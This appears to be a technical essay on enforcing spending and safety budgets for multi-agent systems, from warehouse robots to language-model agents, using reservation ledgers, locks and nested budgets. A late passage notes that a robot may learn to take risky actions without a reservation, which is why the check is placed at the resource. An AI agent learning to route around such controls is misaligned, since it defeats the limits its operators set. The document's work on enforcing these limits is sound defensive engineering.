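Software that enforces the limit can still overshoot it if it acts only after the budget is used up. Silva (2026), in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, trains five agents to defend a simulated computer network. An agent can restore a compromised machine, which takes the machine offline, but the five together may do this at most 50 times per run. After the 50th restoration, a guard blocks any more.

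As written, the remaining budget counts only earlier steps. If the agents have made 49 restorations, all five can make another in the same step, bringing the total to 54. In general, if $n$ agents can each use up to $m$ units in one step, the total can exceed a whole-number limit by as much as $nm-1$ under this kind of guard. Two robots whose shortcuts can each cause six near misses could exceed the limit by as many as eleven.

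Silva acknowledges that the guard doesn't guarantee that runs stay within the limit, and measures violations instead. The full system exceeded the limit of 50 in 13.8% of runs, while every method trained without cost limits exceeded it in all runs. These figures don't show how many overruns came from agents acting in the same step, because the agents were also trained with a penalty on cost.

Late checks also occur in commercial tools for language-model agents. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 incidents in which such agents spent more money or computation than their operators intended. Khan selected 21 GitHub projects that had at least 1,000 stars (user bookmarks) and either offered a budget setting or had a fault report about excessive cost. A search of their fault reports for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop" gave 167 candidates. Khan kept 110 that stated a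 loss, described a specific mechanism or had an acknowledgement from the project's maintainers. These were the 63 incidents, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for budget features and 5 borderline cases.

The largest reported loss was about $2,150. Khan places 11 of the 110 entries in a group where the problem arises from delegating work to several agents, but a second reader agreed only moderately on which mechanism each entry belonged to. The two readers agreed much more closely on a different set of labels, under which 82 of the 110 entries are faults that users reported, so that agreement doesn't confirm the figure of 63. Khan looked for projects that had overruns, so the collection can't show how common they are.

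Khan ran an agent that keeps retrying a failed task under five existing tools, with a limit of two cents. All five tools exceeded the limit in all 30 runs. Three of them limit the number of steps or turns, which limits spending only loosely. The other two track money but check it only after each call to the model has returned, so they allow one call too many. Khan's own software, which sets money aside before each call, never exceeded the limit. The 30 runs were almost identical because Khan had switched off the model's randomness, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it fails in practice.

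### Estimate, reserve, act, settle

A reservation removes budget from the account before an action starts, so that no other agent can spend it. Let $S$ be the cost so far and $H$ the total of all open reservations. The ledger processes each action in four steps:

1. **Estimate.** Find $r$, the most that the action could cost.
2. **Reserve.** If $S+H+r\le B$, add $r$ to $H$. Otherwise refuse the action.
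3. **Act.** Carry out the action.
4. **Settle.** Measure the actual cost $c$, remove $r$ from $H$ and add $c$ to $S$.

If the estimate was right, $c$ is at most $r$, so settling never increases $S+H$. Only step 2 can increase $S+H$, and that step keeps it within $B$. The total therefore stays within the limit however many agents act at once, even if all their actions go badly.

In the opening example, A's reservation changes what B finds:

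| Moment | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A reserves six | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| B asks for six and the ledger refuses | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A finishes with two near misses | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| B asks again and reserves six | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The check and the deduction in step 2 have to happen as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, A and B could both pass the check before either deduction is recorded, and together overspend the budget. A lock prevents this by making requests take turns. The ledger can instead give the count a version number, a method Heng describes for agents' actions in general. If A and B both read version 7 and A's reservation creates version 8, the ledger rejects B's request because it relies on version 7, and B has to read the count again.

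Settling makes strict limits much less wasteful. Under a strict fixed split, ten units allow only ten fast corners. With reservations, a robot sets aside one unit before each corner and gets it back if nobody was there. If one corner in ten leads to a near miss, ten units last for 100 corners on average, and the total still never exceeds ten. This assumes that one corner can cause at most one near miss and that the outcome reaches the ledger soon afterwards.

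An hourly share works the same way, as a reservation that lasts an hour. The inequality in step 2 is the earlier rule for moving budget.

### Three calls at the same moment

Khan tested reservations on an agent that starts three child agents at the same time. Each child makes one call to a language model. Khan ran five versions of the test, 30 times each. The software estimates that a call costs 31 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), but in most versions it costs 23.

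| Version | Limit | Calls allowed | Units spent | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common count, updated only after the call | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Common count with a lock and reservations, in Python | 60 | 1 | 23 | None |
| Separate quotas of 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Separate quotas of 33 | 100 | 3 | 69 | None |
| Common count with a lock and reservations, in Rust | 60 | 1 | 1 | None |

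In the first version, all three children checked the count before any of them had recorded its spending. This happened on every run because the program always starts the children in the same way. Khan built the example to reproduce the fault, so its 30 failures in 30 runs don't show how often real systems would fail. The fault also matters only when the limit is tight, since the same program stays within any limit of 69 or more.

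The second version allowed one call, because the first child's reservation of 31 units left only 29 in the common account. Splitting the same 60 units into separate quotas of 20 allowed no calls. This is the main disadvantage of quotas when single actions are large. Suppose four robots share a limit of ten near misses, and every move needs a reservation of three. Equal quotas of 2.5 stop all four, while a common account lets three move at once. TeamBench's quotas avoided this problem because one command used only a fourteenth or a sixth of a quota.

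The common account could have done better still if the refused children had waited. After the first call settled at 23 units, 37 remained, enough for a second reservation. There still wouldn't have been enough for a third call, since three calls cost 69. Waiting wouldn't have helped under the quotas, because no child's quota would ever have risen from 20 units to the 31 needed for a reservation.

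The last version repeats the second in the programming language Rust, with a much shorter prompt that used only one unit. It again allowed one call, because the reservation was still 31 units while the other children made their requests. Khan included it to separate the effect of Rust from that of the quotas, since the third and fourth versions use both. Those two versions use a type of value that a program can't copy or use again after handing it over. When Khan tried to write the faulty first version with this type, the program didn't compile.

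A correctly written lock in Python prevented overruns just as well as the special type. Khan acknowledges that the type's benefit is narrower: it protects against a programmer who forgets the lock. Khan also notes that none of the 21 surveyed projects is written in Rust and that the protection doesn't extend beyond a single running program. Robots with their own computers would therefore need to share a ledger over a network.

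### Budgets inside budgets

When subordinates have subordinates of their own, one action may fall under several limits. Suppose the warehouse has ten near misses left, the packing-area team has two, and robot A, which belongs to that team, has four. If A tries to reserve three, the ledger must reject the request because the team has only two left. If A requests two, the ledger deducts two at all three levels in one step.

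*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for language-model agents that uses this rule. An agent can start other agents, and the system charges each agent's use to its own budget and to those of all the agents above it. The budgets cover tool calls, data and computing time. When an operator starts a new agent from a saved copy of an old one, the new agent's budget comes out of the current parent's, so that copying an agent doesn't also copy its allowance.

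This arrangement lets the individual caps add up to more than the team's limit. If three robots share a limit of six near misses, each could have a cap of four. No robot could use the whole team's budget, and none would have to leave two near misses unused for another robot that turned out not to need them. But every action has to update the accounts all the way to the top, so the top account has to handle many updates in a large system.

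*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a library that splits the budget when one agent hands work to another. If a parent with ten units gives its child four, the parent keeps six, and the child can spend its four without consulting anyone. The library also prevents a parent with a limited budget from creating a child with an unlimited one. It tracks tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process), tool calls and money.

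Version 0.0.3 of the library accepted negative amounts, so a parent with ten units could give its child −5 and end up with 15. The two balances still added up to ten, so a check of their sum would have missed that the parent could overspend by five units. Version 0.0.4 requires all amounts to be finite and non-negative. A ledger therefore has to check each balance as well as the total, and it should apply the same rule to reservations and settlements. Version 0.0.4 also fixed a fault that let agents continue after their money had run out. Sikaroudi's experiments test whether agents ask customers for confirmation, so they don't show how well the budgets work.

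### When nobody knows what happened

A reservation is easy to settle when the result is known. But if robot A reserves three near misses, enters a busy aisle and loses its connection, the ledger can't show whether A caused three near misses, caused none, or never entered the aisle.

Zhang separates three cases. If the system has no record that it prepared the action, the action never started. If it prepared the action and can show that it never sent the instruction, it cancels the reservation. If the instruction may have gone out, the system treats the outcome as unknown and, without a better measurement, counts the full reservation as spent. In the example, A's three units count as spent unless other evidence, such as camera footage, shows a lower number.

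The system also doesn't repeat an action whose outcome is unknown, since the first attempt may have worked. For the same reason, it doesn't treat a missing reply or a crashed program as evidence that nothing happened. In the warehouse, automatically releasing A's reservation after, say, a minute without news would return budget to the other robots when the planner has the least information about A.

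These rules work only if the software saves the reservation and the intended action together before sending the instruction. If it sent the instruction first and crashed before saving, the restarted ledger would have no record of an action that might already have caused harm. If the software crashes after the action but before settlement, the reservation stays open until the system or an operator resolves it. This protects the total, but frequent crashes can tie up much of the budget.

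### What reservations cost

Estimates must be high enough to be safe, but each overestimate holds back budget that other agents could use. Khan measured these overestimates for calls to language models, where the final price depends on the length of the text. The default estimate reserves 2.5 times the actual cost at the median and 6.2 times on average. An estimate learned from experience lowers the median to 2.1. Asking the model's provider to count the text beforehand brings it close to 1, but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to every call.

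In a small trial on an existing Rust framework, Khan gave an agent 40 tasks and a budget of five cents. The software allowed 22 tasks, which cost 4.04 cents in total, and refused the other 18. The allowed tasks cost about 0.18 cents each on average, but the software had to reserve about 1.04 cents for each one, so it refused all further tasks once the balance fell below that amount. The unspent 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more tasks.

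When agents act one after another, overestimating what each will spend wastes at most about one reservation at the end, as it did here. When they act at the same time, it limits how many can act at once. If ten robots each cause at most one near miss per move but must reserve five, a shared limit of ten lets only two move together. The other eight have to wait, and any work that can't be delayed is lost.

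Underestimating the cost is more dangerous, because the actual cost can exceed the reservation and push the total over the limit. A Python copy of Khan's method overspent with two providers for this reason. Some language models also generate hidden reasoning that adds to the bill but doesn't count towards their output limit. For these models, Khan recommends the providers' own controls as the main protection.

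For near misses, the designer may have to enforce a maximum rather than estimate one. A robot with a reservation of two could slow to a crawl after its second near miss, much as a provider cuts off a model's answer at the agreed length. Without such a rule, a robot that meets an unexpected crowd could exceed any estimate. The designer still has to show that crawling can't cause a third near miss.

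Asking for permission also takes time. If the ledger replies in a tenth of a second, a robot travelling at two metres per second covers 20 centimetres while it waits, so it has to ask before it reaches the corner. If the ledger doesn't reply, the robot has to take the slow route. The planner can reduce the number of messages by reserving budget for a whole aisle and returning the remainder at the end, but more budget goes unused in the meantime.

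The ledger also has to control something physical. A robot that can take a fast corner without a reservation may do so because of a programming error or because it has learned to. Zhang argues that a check in an outer layer of software isn't enough and puts the check where the action touches a resource. For a robot, this could be the speed controller, which would allow fast corners only while a valid reservation is open.

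A ledger checks only that a request fits the remaining budget, so it can approve a poor use of it. If it accepts requests in order of arrival, robot B can reserve the last two near misses for a shortcut that saves half a pallet, just before robot A requests them to save three. The planner can keep some of the budget from B by capping how much B can reserve, or it can require requests to save more pallets per near miss as the budget runs low.
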